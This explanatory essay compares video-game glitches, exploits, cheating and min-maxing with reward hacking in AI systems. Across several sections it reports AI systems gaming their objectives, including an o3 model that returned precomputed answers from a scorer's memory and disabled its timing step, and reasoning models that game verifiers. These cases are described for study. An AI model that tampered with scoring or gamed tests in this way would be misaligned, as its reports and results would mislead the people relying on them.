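# Game exploits, min-maxing and speedrunning compared with reward hacking in AI

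## Goals, rules and scores

CoastRunners is a video game about racing boats. Most players see at once that the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives none directly for getting round the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play for points. The program steered its boat into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the program scored about 20% more on average than human players.

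AI researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, and the boat is still their stock example. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) felt unable to start a talk on the subject without it, and added that people tend to know reward hacking when they see it. That is true, but it doesn't help much as a definition. People who play games do something similar all the time when they find a strategy that the designers never had in mind but that the rules allow or a mistake in the code makes possible. OpenAI's boat is primitive by the standards of 2026, but its simplicity makes it easy to analyse.

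The designer's goal in CoastRunners was a boat race, which human players understood without being told. The rules set what a player may do and what earns points, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that circling broke one. Code does what its programmers typed, which is not always what they meant, but here it seems to have worked as planned when targets came back after a while and a burning boat could carry on. The problem was that the score counted targets, which did not match the goal of racing, while the rules and code had no obvious fault.

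The flaw can also be in the game's code. OpenAI's *Retro Contest*, about a set of games for training agents, shows a program that learned to slip through the walls of a level to move right and score more. The designers presumably meant those walls to be solid, but the code didn't make them solid.

CoastRunners also had two sets of designers. The game's developers awarded points for hitting targets, which did little harm with human players because the vast majority of them raced anyway. Researchers at OpenAI then added the game to an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the points would reflect progress in the race. The score had been good enough for people who already wanted to race, but now it alone had to define racing for a machine.

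### Learning from a number

OpenAI's program, or agent, learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, and training makes actions that led to high numbers more likely. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which introduced the software behind the experiment, describes how agents began from scratch and would "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials", learning to repeat whatever happened to bring high numbers.

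The reward function is the rule that turns what the agent does into a number. Researchers can write one by hand, but OpenAI's Universe came with a thousand small browser games, which stored their results in too many different ways for OpenAI to read success from each game's memory. For many of these games, a neural network instead read the score from the screen and passed it to the agent as its reward.

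What comes out of training is a policy, the agent's way of choosing actions in each situation. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard notation. If the agent takes action a₀ in situation s₀, then a₁ in s₁ and so on, and R is the reward function, the return of the whole run is

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest return on average. Nothing else enters into it. If R counts targets, a finish line adds nothing to the sum.

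A rough calculation, using invented numbers and ignoring γ, shows how circling can outscore racing. Suppose a boat that races properly can hit 60 targets before the finish ends its run, and that one turn round the lagoon takes five seconds and hits three. Circling yields 36 targets a minute, so it draws level after 100 seconds and keeps scoring. The real agent scored only about a fifth more than people did, yet its behaviour had almost nothing to do with racing. A modest advantage in points is enough for training to favour one policy over another.

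Points along the way can help an agent learn. An agent that begins by pressing keys at random may almost never finish a race, so if it were rewarded only for finishing, it would have very little to learn from. Researchers therefore often add smaller rewards for steps towards the goal, a technique known as reward shaping. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the CoastRunners targets as a case of shaping gone wrong, in which the extra rewards changed the best policy from racing to going in circles.

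The agent does not distinguish between what the designer wants, the rules, the code and the score. The designer's wishes reach it only through the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published six months before OpenAI's boat example, describes an agent that finds a programming error in its own reward function and uses it to collect an enormous reward. Amodei and colleagues wrote that, from the agent's point of view, "this is not a bug, but simply how the ...", and that exploiting it is as valid a strategy as any other.

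### Goodhart's law

The researchers trained on the score mostly because what they wanted was hard to write down and the score was already there. Such a measurable stand-in is called a proxy. OpenAI remarked that proxies often work well, and modern AI depends on them heavily. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some current examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing automated tests for working code.

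The general worry about proxies is much older than the boat example. It is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s. The popular wording is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with an office-cleaning robot. A robot that cleans more normally uses more bleach, so a designer might use bleach consumption to measure cleaning. But a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain, and bleach consumption would then no longer measure cleaning.

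Karwowski and colleagues made Goodhart's law testable by comparing a true reward, which is what the designer really wants, with a proxy for it. The law predicts that as training on the proxy intensifies, the true reward will rise, peak and then fall, even as the proxy keeps rising. They measured the fall as the difference between the highest true reward reached during training and the true reward at the end. Their tests used small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly drawn true rewards. They tested each true reward with ten proxies, ranging from close copies to unrelated ones. The fall appeared in 19.3% of the experiments.

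That is common enough to worry about and a long way from always. The figure also depends on how the experimenters sampled their worlds and rewards, so it gives no estimate of how often a proxy chosen by a sensible engineer will fail. What it does undercut is the fatalistic reading of the slogan, in which every measure goes bad the moment somebody aims at it. Some proxies hold up under pressure. (Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, made this precise by calling a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward.)

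Not every failure follows the rise-and-fall pattern, either. The boat may have, since an agent that has just learned to steer at targets would tend to move some way along the course, but OpenAI did not report the early stages of training. An agent could also find a bug in its first hour and never do anything useful.

### Gaming a specification

Specification gaming is a broader term that covers all these cases. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This behaviour doesn't have to involve a reward function or a machine. Their everyday example is a student who gets good marks for homework by copying somebody else's answers.

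In one robotics example, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward without the difficult work of picking up the block and placing it accurately.

For someone testing a learning algorithm, the flipped block is closer to a success than a failure, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, because the algorithm found a new way to do exactly what was rewarded. They blame the specification rather than the learning. They also place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move with which the Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Both were unexpected solutions that scored well. People admire Move 37 because winning at Go was all the designers wanted.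 The group concedes that there is no objective way to separate ingenuity from gaming. Someone who sees only the behaviour, without knowing what the designer wanted, cannot tell which it is.

### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Strictly, reward hacking is the kind of specification gaming in which an agent exploits the reward it trains on, but people also use the term more loosely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes it as exploitation of "the reward signal or evaluation mechanism". Grouping the two under one term causes a good deal of confusion.

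Training on a flawed reward signal makes an agent into something its designers did not want. The circling boat is a clear example, as are the language models in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), which learned to produce answers that satisfied an automatic checker while avoiding the reasoning the task was supposed to require. The result need not look like cheating. Rogero recounts how OpenAI, wanting to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, trained with a reward model that happened to score text higher when it mentioned goblins and similar creatures. This small flaw in the reward led several versions of ChatGPT to develop a fixation on goblins, although they had not rigged a test or dodged a user's instruction.

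An evaluation mechanism can score a model after its training is over. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, includes an example involving OpenAI's model o3. METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program o3 wrote searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure the real running time. METR called this reward hacking, as most people would, although its scorer was not training o3. METR noted in a footnote that the model receives no reward for its scores on these tests.

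*Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls this "task gaming", which is a better name. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, prefer "deployment-time specification gaming". NIST, the US government's standards institute, reserves "reward hacking" for training and calls this behaviour cheating on evaluations. These distinctions have not become standard. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, defines reward hacking as cheating on a task to pass an automated check, regardless of how the model was trained. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks, with a subheading about whether this was the end of reward hacking.

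The loose usage would be harmless if task gaming always came from a flawed training reward. METR thinks that o3's did: the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and kept doing it in tests that looked similar. That is plausible, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have evidence that points in the same direction. They compared four pairs of openly available models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, in eight settings that offered a chance to game the task. In one setting, a file that should have described a task was empty, and the model could report the problem or make up an answer that would pass a loose check. The additional training raised the rate of gaming in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase across the models was 301% in coding tasks and 43% elsewhere, which makes sense if much of the training was on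 code.

This shows that the training mattered, but not that its rewards were faulty. The models may have been rewarded for cheating, or they may have learned persistence from sound rewards and then applied it when they couldn't succeed honestly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave both possibilities open. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* adds that models can pick up task gaming from reading documents about reward hacking, or from training in which every outcome was marked correctly. A developer who assumes that a cheating model must have had a faulty reward will therefore look for a flaw that may not exist.

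The word "reward" also suggests that the machine wants the reward itself. Turner argues in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that current language models do not try to maximise their reward signals, but sometimes find unintended ways to look as if they have done the task. A doctored test result cannot show whether he is right about a given model, because a system that wanted reward and a system that wanted to appear to have finished the task could doctor it in the same way.

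The agent steering the boat could not have known that it was reward hacking because, as METR notes, it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people expected the game to go. A person circling the same lagoon for points would know that there was a race on. In many games, players score without doing what the designer meant, often with more skill than that agent had, so it is natural to ask whether doing this gives them an insight into reward hacking that others lack.

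## Glitches, exploits and cheating in games

In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, a fantasy adventure game that Nintendo released in 1998, players are meant to finish three dungeons before they can get past a certain door. Speedrunners get through it much earlier by making the hero, Link, hop sideways at exactly the right moment. His momentum carries him slightly into the wall, and from there he can jump through the closed door. They also reach distant ledges by making Link jump while holding a lit bomb, because the blast pushes him further. When the next objective is a long walk away, they sometimes kill Link because the game revives him somewhere more convenient.

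Nintendo presumably intended none of these tricks, but they are not all of one kind. *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, Ricksand's 2021 article about which tricks belong in a "glitchless" speedrun (an attempt to finish a game as fast as possible without glitches), borrows a distinction from a video maker called EZScape. Glitches and exploits both have unintended results, but a glitch is an unintended mechanic and an exploit is an intended one. Passing through the closed door is a glitch, while the bomb jump is an exploit, because the designers meant explosions to push Link about, though not as a way of travelling. This sense of "exploit" is narrower than the everyday one, which covers almost any advantage that the designers did not intend, including glitches.

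Cheat codes differ from glitches and exploits because developers build them into the game. In the shooting game *DOOM*, players can type key combinations to get weapons, health or invulnerability. *Breaking the Rules*, a chapter of Salen and Zimmerman's textbook *Rules of Play* (2003), notes that some codes are tools left over from development, but that developers often add them for players to enjoy. By EZScape's test, a cheat code is an intended mechanic with an intended result, like ordinary play, but speedrunners still ban cheat codes.

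Tampering with a game from outside changes the game itself. A GameShark, for instance, is a device that alters a game's code, so a player who uses one is no longer playing quite what the developers released.

EZScape's distinction is useful, but it depends on how the mechanic is described. In *Deus Ex*, players can stick explosive mines to walls. After the game's release, they discovered that they could also stand on the mines and use several as a ladder to climb a wall, which ruined many carefully designed levels. The designers intended mines to stick to walls, so the trick looks like an exploit in the narrow sense. But if the mechanic is described as standing on mines, perhaps nobody intended it, which would make the trick a glitch.

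Developers can also decide after the fact whether something is a bug or a feature. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (Backus, 2025) recounts research by Švelch on two games from the same developer, both of which sold in-game advantages for real money. In one game, a bug let players get round the purchases, and the developer fixed it. In the other, a bug made gathering materials slightly quicker without directly replacing anything on sale, and the developer declared it a feature.

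### What players assume and what the code allows

An earlier account of these tricks, Scully-Blaker's *A Practiced Practice* (2014), separates a game's implicit rules from its explicit ones. Implicit rules are what an ordinary player takes for granted, such as that Link can't walk through doors in *Ocarina of Time*. Explicit rules are what the code actually permits, which includes Link passing through a door in one temple after a well-timed sideways hop. Scully-Blaker argues that speedrunners break the implicit rules but do not cheat under the explicit ones, because "explicit rules cannot be broken".

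*On Digital Cheating* (2016) compares soccer with its video game version. Nothing physically stops a soccer player from picking up the ball and running with it, so the rule against doing so works only because players go along with it. If the video game's controls offer no way to pick up the ball, players don't have to resist the temptation.

Ricksand objects that it is unclear whether the ordinary player means everyone who has ever played the game, the people who bought it in 1998, or those playing it now. If it means those playing now, the implicit rules change whenever the audience does. Ricksand also objects that players' expectations are hard to establish in a fantasy setting. One whole dungeon in *Ocarina of Time* is full of walls that look solid but that the player has to walk through. Scully-Blaker (2018), in *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, later added that players' assumptions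 can come from the conventions of video games as well as from immersion in a particular world. That helps a little, since players have learned from plenty of other games that walls are solid, but it doesn't settle whose assumptions count.

The explicit rules have a different problem, because they include cheat codes if they include everything the code permits. Scully-Blaker also divides speedruns into those that resemble an extremely efficient version of the play the designers imagined and those that use glitches to break the game's sequence. Ricksand points out that the bomb jump fits neither description. A designer's ideal player would be unlikely to blow himself up on purpose, but the explosion isn't a glitch, since it works as it should.

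One of Scully-Blaker's own examples complicates the idea that explicit rules are unbreakable. Speedrunners have finished *Pokémon Yellow* with 0:00 on the clock by corrupting its saved data from within the game and so rewriting its memory. Scully-Blaker takes this to suggest that even a game's code can be a set of implicit rules. If so, the only unbreakable rules may be those of the machine that runs the game.

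### Three theories from the philosophy of sport

Philosophers of sport have long argued about what belongs to a game, and Ricksand tries out three of their theories on speedrunning.

Formalists hold that a game is its rules, so anyone who breaks them has stopped playing. Fred D'Agostino pointed out in 1981 that if cheaters aren't playing the game, it makes little sense to penalise them for how they play it. Video games raise the opposite problem, because if the code is the rules, nobody can break them. A formalist then has to accept all three of the *Ocarina of Time* tricks: going through the door, the bomb jump and the deliberate death. Cheat codes have to be acceptable too, because the original programmers wrote them. Only altering the code, with something like a GameShark, is still forbidden. That distinction is clear, but it doesn't help people who want to hold a race without glitches.

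Conventionalists hold that a game also consists of what its players have agreed, sometimes called its ethos. If two basketball teams agree to change a rule, they are playing a modified game in which neither side has an unfair advantage. Speedrunners can similarly allow the door trick in one category of run, forbid it in another, and ban cheat codes from both. The bomb jump and the deliberate death are also fine wherever the competitors have accepted them.

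Ricksand, following Nicholas Dixon, objects that conventionalism only describes what people accept. A conventionalist has no grounds for criticising a popular practice, and the same speedrun could be invalid one year and a world record the next. How much that matters depends on what the rules are for. Basketball has changed its rules many times, and people still find it worth competing at. An agreement can be somewhat arbitrary and still make a contest fair, as long as everyone knows about it beforehand.

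Interpretivists want a reason behind the agreement. They look for the best account of a game's purpose, including the skills it tests, and judge practices by that account. This easily rules out invincibility codes, which defeat the purpose of a game about avoiding damage. It also rules out the door trick, since a player who skips three dungeons has skipped much of the test. Unfortunately, it rules out the bomb jump and the deliberate death as well. In ordinary play, being caught in an explosion is a punishment and dying is something to avoid, so a player who uses either as transport is wilfully misreading its role in the game.

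Even hurrying is suspect on this view, because the purpose of most games is not to finish them as quickly as possible. An interpretivist could reply that a speedrun is a separate game with its own purpose. Somebody would then have to decide which tricks suit that purpose, and Ricksand thinks this decision would again depend on an agreement among speedrunners.

His own proposal is that a glitchless run may use any mechanic that does not contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Explosions push people around in Hyrule, where *Ocarina of Time* takes place, so the bomb jump is allowed, but hopping through a solid door is not. The deliberate death is harder to classify, because it depends on whether Link's return to life is an event in Hyrule or just how the game restarts after a failure.

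Ricksand admits that the test does not help with abstract games, which have no fictional world, and that a determined fan could explain any glitch as magic. Its one advantage over a test based on the designers' intentions is that players can apply it themselves. For example, someone who sees a heavy stone door can work out what it is for without asking the designers.

### Dying on purpose

Basketball players whose team is behind near the end of a game sometimes foul an opponent deliberately. They want the referee to notice because, although the foul brings a penalty, it stops play before the other team can run out the clock. Philosophers call this a strategic foul, and Warren Fraleigh argues that it isn't cheating. He defines cheating as deliberately violating the shared understanding of the rules to gain an advantage, while trying to avoid detection and escape the penalty.

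Deathwarping, in which speedrunners kill Link to move him, works in a similar way. The trick succeeds only if the game registers his death and brings him back at a set location as usual. Ricksand contrasts this with a trick in a later Zelda game, *The Wind Waker*, where Link's health falls to zero but he picks up a healing item before the game registers that he has died. He considers this clearly cheating because the player prevents the game from detecting the death. He says much the same about passing through walls, where the player finds blind spots in the code that tracks Link's position.

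The comparison is limited because a foul breaks a rule, and *Ocarina of Time* has no rule against dying. Also, not all exploits in the narrow sense carry a penalty. For example, speedrunners make Link walk backwards because it is faster, and they lose nothing by doing so. A closer match may be the Fire Temple, where they run straight across lava instead of jumping between platforms. They would rather keep their health, but they accept losing some to save time.

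The part about detection is less convincing. Someone who hides a foul deceives a referee, but a collision check that misses Link can't be deceived, because it has no beliefs. Speedrunners who broadcast themselves going through a wall also hide nothing from the people who will judge the run.

Ricksand also considers defending exploits on the ground that they take skill. Robert Simon argued that strategic fouls can be as difficult and psychologically complex as normal play, and some exploits are harder than the route the designers planned. But if skill decided what is allowed, much ordinary play would be ruled out. *Devil May Cry* has an item called Holy Water that instantly kills every enemy on the screen. Using it takes no skill, but it is neither a glitch nor an exploit.

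### What players call cheating

Players don't agree on where cheating begins. Consalvo spent four years asking them about it, and in *Rule Sets, Cheating, and Magic Circles* (2005) she describes people who firmly said they would never cheat but became much less certain when she asked what they meant. Many defined cheating narrowly and broke rules freely. They looked up solutions because they were stuck, used codes to skip boring parts, or just enjoyed playing God. Her paper *Gaining Advantage* (2005) drew on interviews with 24 players and an open-ended survey of 50 more.

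Some players' justifications for cheating fit the philosophers' theories quite well. *There is No Magic Circle* (Consalvo, 2009) describes a player called Paul who said he cheated in a multiplayer game only because everybody else was cheating and they all knew it, which is more or less conventionalism. Another player, Sue, used cheat codes only after she had played through a game on her own. Many players cared about earning their achievements, so cheating could spoil a game for them even when nobody else was involved.

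Consalvo's research describes three broad positions on what counts as cheating. Purists object to any outside help, including a friend's advice. A second group accepts outside help but objects to altering the game's code. A third holds that a person can only cheat another player, a view that course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) sum up as "one cannot cheat the computer". On this view, making oneself invincible in a single-player game isn't cheating, whatever the designers wanted.

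Accounts differ on whether the people who care about the code accept cheat codes. According to the MIT notes, they reject them. According to Engadget's *Serious Games Summit*, a report of a talk by Consalvo, they accept any cheat that the developers built in, such as invincibility in *DOOM*, and object only to hacks. Both positions make sense, the first as a way to protect the game as designed for normal play and the second as a way to protect the software. Interviews and a small survey cannot establish how many players in general hold each view.

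Harm to other players can be a difficult test to apply. WoW Glider was a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, sending a character along a set path to kill monsters and collect what they dropped. Blizzard, the game's developer, considered it a violation of the terms of service and sued its maker. Consalvo argues that Blizzard's view leaves out most of what matters. One player might use Glider to skip hours of play they had already repeated with several other characters, while another might use it to produce advanced characters for sale. Its use could leave fewer resources for other players and change prices in the game's auction houses, but some might be glad that an automated character had cleared the monsters out of their way.

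Backus found a similar concern with harm among the players interviewed, who disliked the use of bugs against other people, especially in tournaments. One complained about competitors who used a bug to kill as many opponents as possible and climb the rankings. Those who talked about speedrunning had no objection to it. Players found accidental bugs funny at first but annoying after many repetitions.

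Backus interviewed only six people, all graduate students in one department and of about the same age, whom Backus knew or acquaintances had suggested. The only other evidence was half an hour from each of two recorded broadcasts by one streamer, whose online community Backus belongs to. Six interviews can show that a view exists and how someone defends it, but they are almost no evidence of how common it is. The agreement with Consalvo's work is weak support, because six people from the same department may well share opinions about games. The broadcasts provide even less evidence about cheating, because they mostly show friends laughing at things going wrong.

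### What an artificial agent could breach

People who argue about cheating often apply different tests. Backus describes a dispute over *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* tournaments in which players used known bugs to win. Their defenders based their argument on the game's code, saying that the players had explored every opportunity in the game and hadn't altered it. Critics were concerned with harm, and replied that one player had gained an unfair advantage over another. Each side could be right by its own test. Two other tests define cheating by the designers' intentions or the players' agreements, and an artificial agent relates differently to each of the four.

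EZScape's definitions depend on what the designer intended, not on the player's state of mind, so they apply even to a program that doesn't know it is in a game. The agent that slipped through walls in OpenAI's Retro Contest used a glitch. The boat that circled in *CoastRunners* used an exploit in the narrow sense, since the targets seem to have reappeared as the developers planned.

Code is a firmer barrier, at least for an agent that can only press the game's buttons. Like a human player, it can do only what the code allows. OpenAI's model o3 had more freedom when it disabled part of METR's timing procedure, and this looks more like using a GameShark than like a bomb jump. But people know when they are plugging in a GameShark, while a model that writes and runs programs may find the task and the scoring software on the same computer, separated only by whatever boundary its engineers set,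 if any.

An agent can also do harm without understanding anything. A company that chose a program because of a false speed measurement would be worse off regardless of what the model understood. But harm alone does not make something cheating. For example, in one broadcast that Backus watched, an unforeseen bug got one of the streamer's teammates eliminated, and the players found it hilarious.

Agreement to the rules is the hardest condition for an agent to meet. The boat had never accepted any rules about racing. It also did not meet Fraleigh's definition of a cheat, because it did not deliberately break a shared understanding or try to hide what it did. A language model that has read an instruction not to tamper with a test comes closer, because it has received the rule, although receiving a rule is not quite the same as agreeing to it. With a simpler program, it makes more sense to look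 for the person responsible. Characters controlled by Glider killed monsters and collected loot, as human players do, but it was Glider's users who had accepted Blizzard's terms and broken them.

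## Min-maxing and strategies that spoil a game

Playing for the highest possible number can spoil a game even when nobody uses a bug or a program like Glider. Min-maxing means giving up whatever counts little towards a chosen measure in order to maximise what counts most. Players of tabletop role-playing games do it when they create a character. In the fifth edition of *Dungeons & Dragons*, one method gives them 27 points to spend on six abilities. A score of 8 takes no points and a score of 15, the highest they can buy, takes nine, so they can raise exactly three abilities to 15 if they leave the other three at 8. Someone who wants a warrior that wins fights might choose Strength, Dexterity and Constitution, and accept a character who is dim, unobservant and bad with people. How well this works depends on whether the person running the game has planned mostly fighting or mostly social scenes.

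Video games allow much finer calculations. Christopher Paul's *Optimizing Play* (2011) describes "theorycraft" in *World of Warcraft*, in which players ran experiments and built mathematical models to work out the game's hidden formulas. They used the results to choose equipment, talents and spell order. Much of this work was for raids, in which large groups fight powerful computer-controlled enemies, and players measured many characters by damage per second. One player wrote about improving from 902 to 904, a difference Paul doubted anyone could notice. Some guilds, the standing teams that organise raids, expected recruits to know the calculations already. One of them, Bad Omen, told anyone unwilling to min-max not to apply.

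Damage per second is a proxy for the group's goal, winning the raid. It works fairly well for characters whose job is to do damage, but Paul points out that healers are harder to judge by quantity. He quotes a blogger's remark that a professor who gives twice as many lectures is not twice as good. A player's awareness of danger and ability to get on with the group also matter in a raid, and a min-maxer who goes by the damage figures will give up both.

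### Dominant and degenerate strategies

Min-maxing does no harm in a game where different situations call for different choices, but it becomes a problem when one strategy is best nearly everywhere. In game theory, a strategy is dominant if it gives a better result than every alternative, whatever the other players do. A degenerate strategy stays within the rules but works so well that it crowds out the play the designer intended. Judging whether a strategy is degenerate requires looking at what is left of the game once people adopt it, whereas dominance depends only on the results that each strategy gives.

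Designers often use "dominant strategy" and "degenerate strategy" to mean the same thing. *Breaking the Rules* describes a degenerate strategy as one that exploits a weakness in the design and guarantees success, which sounds much like a dominant strategy. Skeleton Code Machine's *What is a degenerate game state?* takes its definition from geometry, where a circle whose radius shrinks to zero still counts as a circle but has become a point. Similarly, a game degenerates when the players follow its rules but it still collapses into something simpler and different in kind.

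Skeleton Code Machine describes a degenerate strategy that isn't dominant. In a three-player war game, a player who attacks another weakens both of them, which benefits the third. All three may therefore stay behind their defences and wait. Waiting doesn't reliably win, but it spoils the war game because nobody fights. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a dominant strategy that isn't degenerate. Each of the two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but betrayal doesn't spoil the game because the conflict it creates is the point of the puzzle.

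A strategy can also look unbeatable only because the opposition is weak. In the card game *Dominion*, players can follow a formula called Big Money, buying only treasure and scoring cards and choosing among them by how much money they have. It almost always beats novices and leaves the player very little to decide. But adding a single type of card that lets the player draw more cards makes a stronger strategy, and for experienced players, much of the game is finding a way to beat Big Money.

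### A quest and a cave

Suppose a role-playing game has a quest that takes 20 minutes and gives 1,000 points, or 50 points a minute. A nearby cave has a weak enemy worth 30 points that reappears 20 seconds after the player kills it. If killing it takes no time, the player can kill it three times a minute and earn 90 points, so a player who wants the most points per minute will keep killing the enemy instead of doing the quest.

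If the enemy takes t seconds to return, the cave pays

30 × 60/t = 1,800/t points a minute.

This equals the quest's 50 points a minute when t is 36. At 35 seconds the cave yields about 51 points a minute, so the player stays. At 37 it yields just under 49, so the player leaves for the quest. A two-second difference that barely changes the score therefore determines whether the player spends the evening in the cave or on the quest.

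The threshold depends on the risk of failure. If the player fails the quest one time in five and gets nothing for those attempts, the quest averages only 40 points a minute, and the cave is the better choice as long as the enemy returns in less than 45 seconds.

Enjoyment would also affect the choice if the player counted it. When the enemy returns every 20 seconds, the quest earns 40 fewer points a minute, so anyone who values the extra fun at more than that will do the quest. Someone who maximises points alone gives fun no value. Gallant (2021), in *Thwarting Boring Tactics*, recalls that players of the online shooter *Destiny* found a cave much like the one in this example within a week of the game's launch.

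The enemy in the imaginary cave comes back on schedule and gives the reward the designer set, much as the targets in CoastRunners did. Both strategies work without a bug because the score rewards the wrong thing.

### Water finds a crack

Soren Johnson, who worked on the *Civilization* strategy games, thinks players are very likely to end up in the cave. In *Water Finds a Crack* (2011), a column for the magazine Game Developer, he wrote that, given the opportunity, players will "optimize the fun out of a game". The title was a saying on the *Civilization* team, which meant that players will find any hole in the design and use it over and over.

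His simplest case is "lumberjacking" in *Civilization III*. When a worker chops down a forest, the nearest city receives 10 units of production, and later in the game workers can also replant forests. A player who wants maximum production should therefore keep workers endlessly planting and felling trees on every available patch of land, which Johnson calls mind-numbing. This is an exploit by the narrow definition, because planting and chopping both work as intended and only the endless supply is unexpected.

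The *Civilization* series had a worse problem, which players called "infinite city sleaze". Each city works the tile it stands on as well as one tile for each citizen. An empire of 100 citizens therefore works 105 tiles if they live in five cities of 20, and 150 if they live in 50 cities of two. Building many small cities made even the highest difficulty levels easy to beat, but managing them all was miserable.

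Other players spent their time avoiding waste. If a technology needed 100 units of research and a civilisation produced 20 a turn, it took five turns. At 21 a turn it still took five, and the game discarded the surplus. Players learned to adjust their taxes just before each discovery to avoid this, and because food and production worked the same way, they had a reason to visit every city on every turn. Johnson admits that this was a somewhat interesting game in itself, but not the one his team had meant to make.

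Outside his own series, Johnson mentions the "tank-mage" of *Ultima Online*, a character who could wear heavy armour and also cast powerful damaging spells. Min-maxing normally means accepting a weakness in return for a strength, but the tank-mage had so little weakness that it displaced most other kinds of character. In *Morrowind*, a role-playing game that improves skills as players use them, people ran into a wall for hours to raise their Athletics. Johnson attributes this to players trading time for safety and undervaluing their time.

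Johnson doesn't want designers to remove every trick. In *Super Mario Bros.*, players can bounce a turtle shell against a staircase to collect extra lives, and Nintendo's team included this on purpose. When *Civilization III* stopped players from reloading a saved game to get a luckier result in battle, some were grateful, but many missed the trick and a few accused the game of cheating. Johnson's team made the restriction optional.

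Johnson overstates the problem when he says that a player who discovers such an exploit will never be able to play without it again. He was writing from experience as a designer, and the players who tell a designer about their hundred-city empires are probably keener on optimising than most. Even for them, the exploit doesn't always spoil the game. One reader replied to the column that he had used infinite city sleaze in a related game, *Alpha Centauri*, to avoid tedious management, looking after four or five great cities and happily neglecting more than 200 others.

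Johnson opens his column with a passage from *A Theory of Fun* by Raph Koster, a fellow game designer with a gloomier view. Koster writes that "the destiny of games is to become boring, not to be fun". He thinks people enjoy a game while they are learning its patterns. They get frustrated if they can't find any, and once they have mastered them, the game becomes routine because there is nothing left to learn. Most children reach this point with noughts and crosses. If he is right, even a game with no degenerate strategy will eventually bore a good player. A degenerate strategy makes this happen sooner, because there is much less to learn about felling trees than about running an empire.

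Koster's theory explains why lumberjacking is dull. It doesn't explain why anyone carries on with it.

### Why players stick with dull tactics

Gallant, who designs combat systems at the studio Naughty Dog, asked this about himself. He had played the *Dishonored* games, in which the player is an assassin with dozens of weapons and powers, by sneaking past everyone and reloading a saved game whenever something went wrong. He finished without killing anybody and without using most of what the developers had built. Then he played *Deathloop*, from the same developers, which saves only between levels. When his plans failed he had to improvise, and he enjoyed himself much more.

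Gallant explains his earlier behaviour with an idea from the sociologist Gary Alan Fine, who distinguished three layers in someone playing a role-playing game: the fictional character, the player working within the rules, and the person with a life outside the game. Gallant stuck with perfect stealth in *Dishonored* despite a little boredom because it suited all three. The character wanted a peaceful empire, the player got a good rating at the end of each mission, and the person liked to think of himself as someone who would earn the happy ending.

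Gallant concludes that players don't really choose a style, but play in a way that expresses who they are. His evidence suggests that the rules matter at least as much. He was the same person in both games, and he thinks that if *Deathloop* had let him reload, he would have been tempted to do so regardless of the incentives. He also noticed that people testing *The Last of Us Part II* hoarded the supplies that upgraded their character but readily spent the parts that upgraded their weapons. If hoarding were simply in their nature, they should have hoarded both, but they could use the supplies at any time and the parts only at workbenches, which were usually at least an hour apart.

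A goal can also displace a player's original reason for playing. Jaffe (2019), in *Cursed Problems in Game Design*, recalls starting *The Sims*, a simulation of domestic life, by making up stories about the characters. Once the game offered him goals, he put all his effort into better houses and careers. He made his character an astronaut, found nothing further to achieve, and soon stopped playing. Jaffe grants that this doesn't happen to everyone, but he thinks that "players will rarely optimize for their own enjoyment" and that designers shouldn't count on them to avoid something just because it is unpleasant.

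Some players may also assume that the way to win is the way to have fun. Mark Rosewater, a designer of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, takes this view in Wizards of the Coast's *Twenty Years, Twenty Lessons—Part 2* (2016). His example is *Unhinged*, a set of joke cards from 2004. Some of them let a player take a card back whenever an opponent said a certain word, touched their face or laughed. The best defence was to sit still and say nothing, so players did better by not laughing at cards meant to be funny. Rosewater thinks most players will do whatever wins, even if it isn't fun, and then blame the game. He thinks they are right to do so, since finding the fun is the designer's job.

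Competition also pushes players toward strategies that spoil a game, whatever their psychology. Johnson notes that in multiplayer *Civilization*, players who refused to micromanage every city fell behind those who did. Paul (2024), in a book also called *Optimizing Play*, compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by taking a little more of a shared resource and together they ruin it. Each player does better by finding the most effective tactic, but the game becomes stale for everyone.

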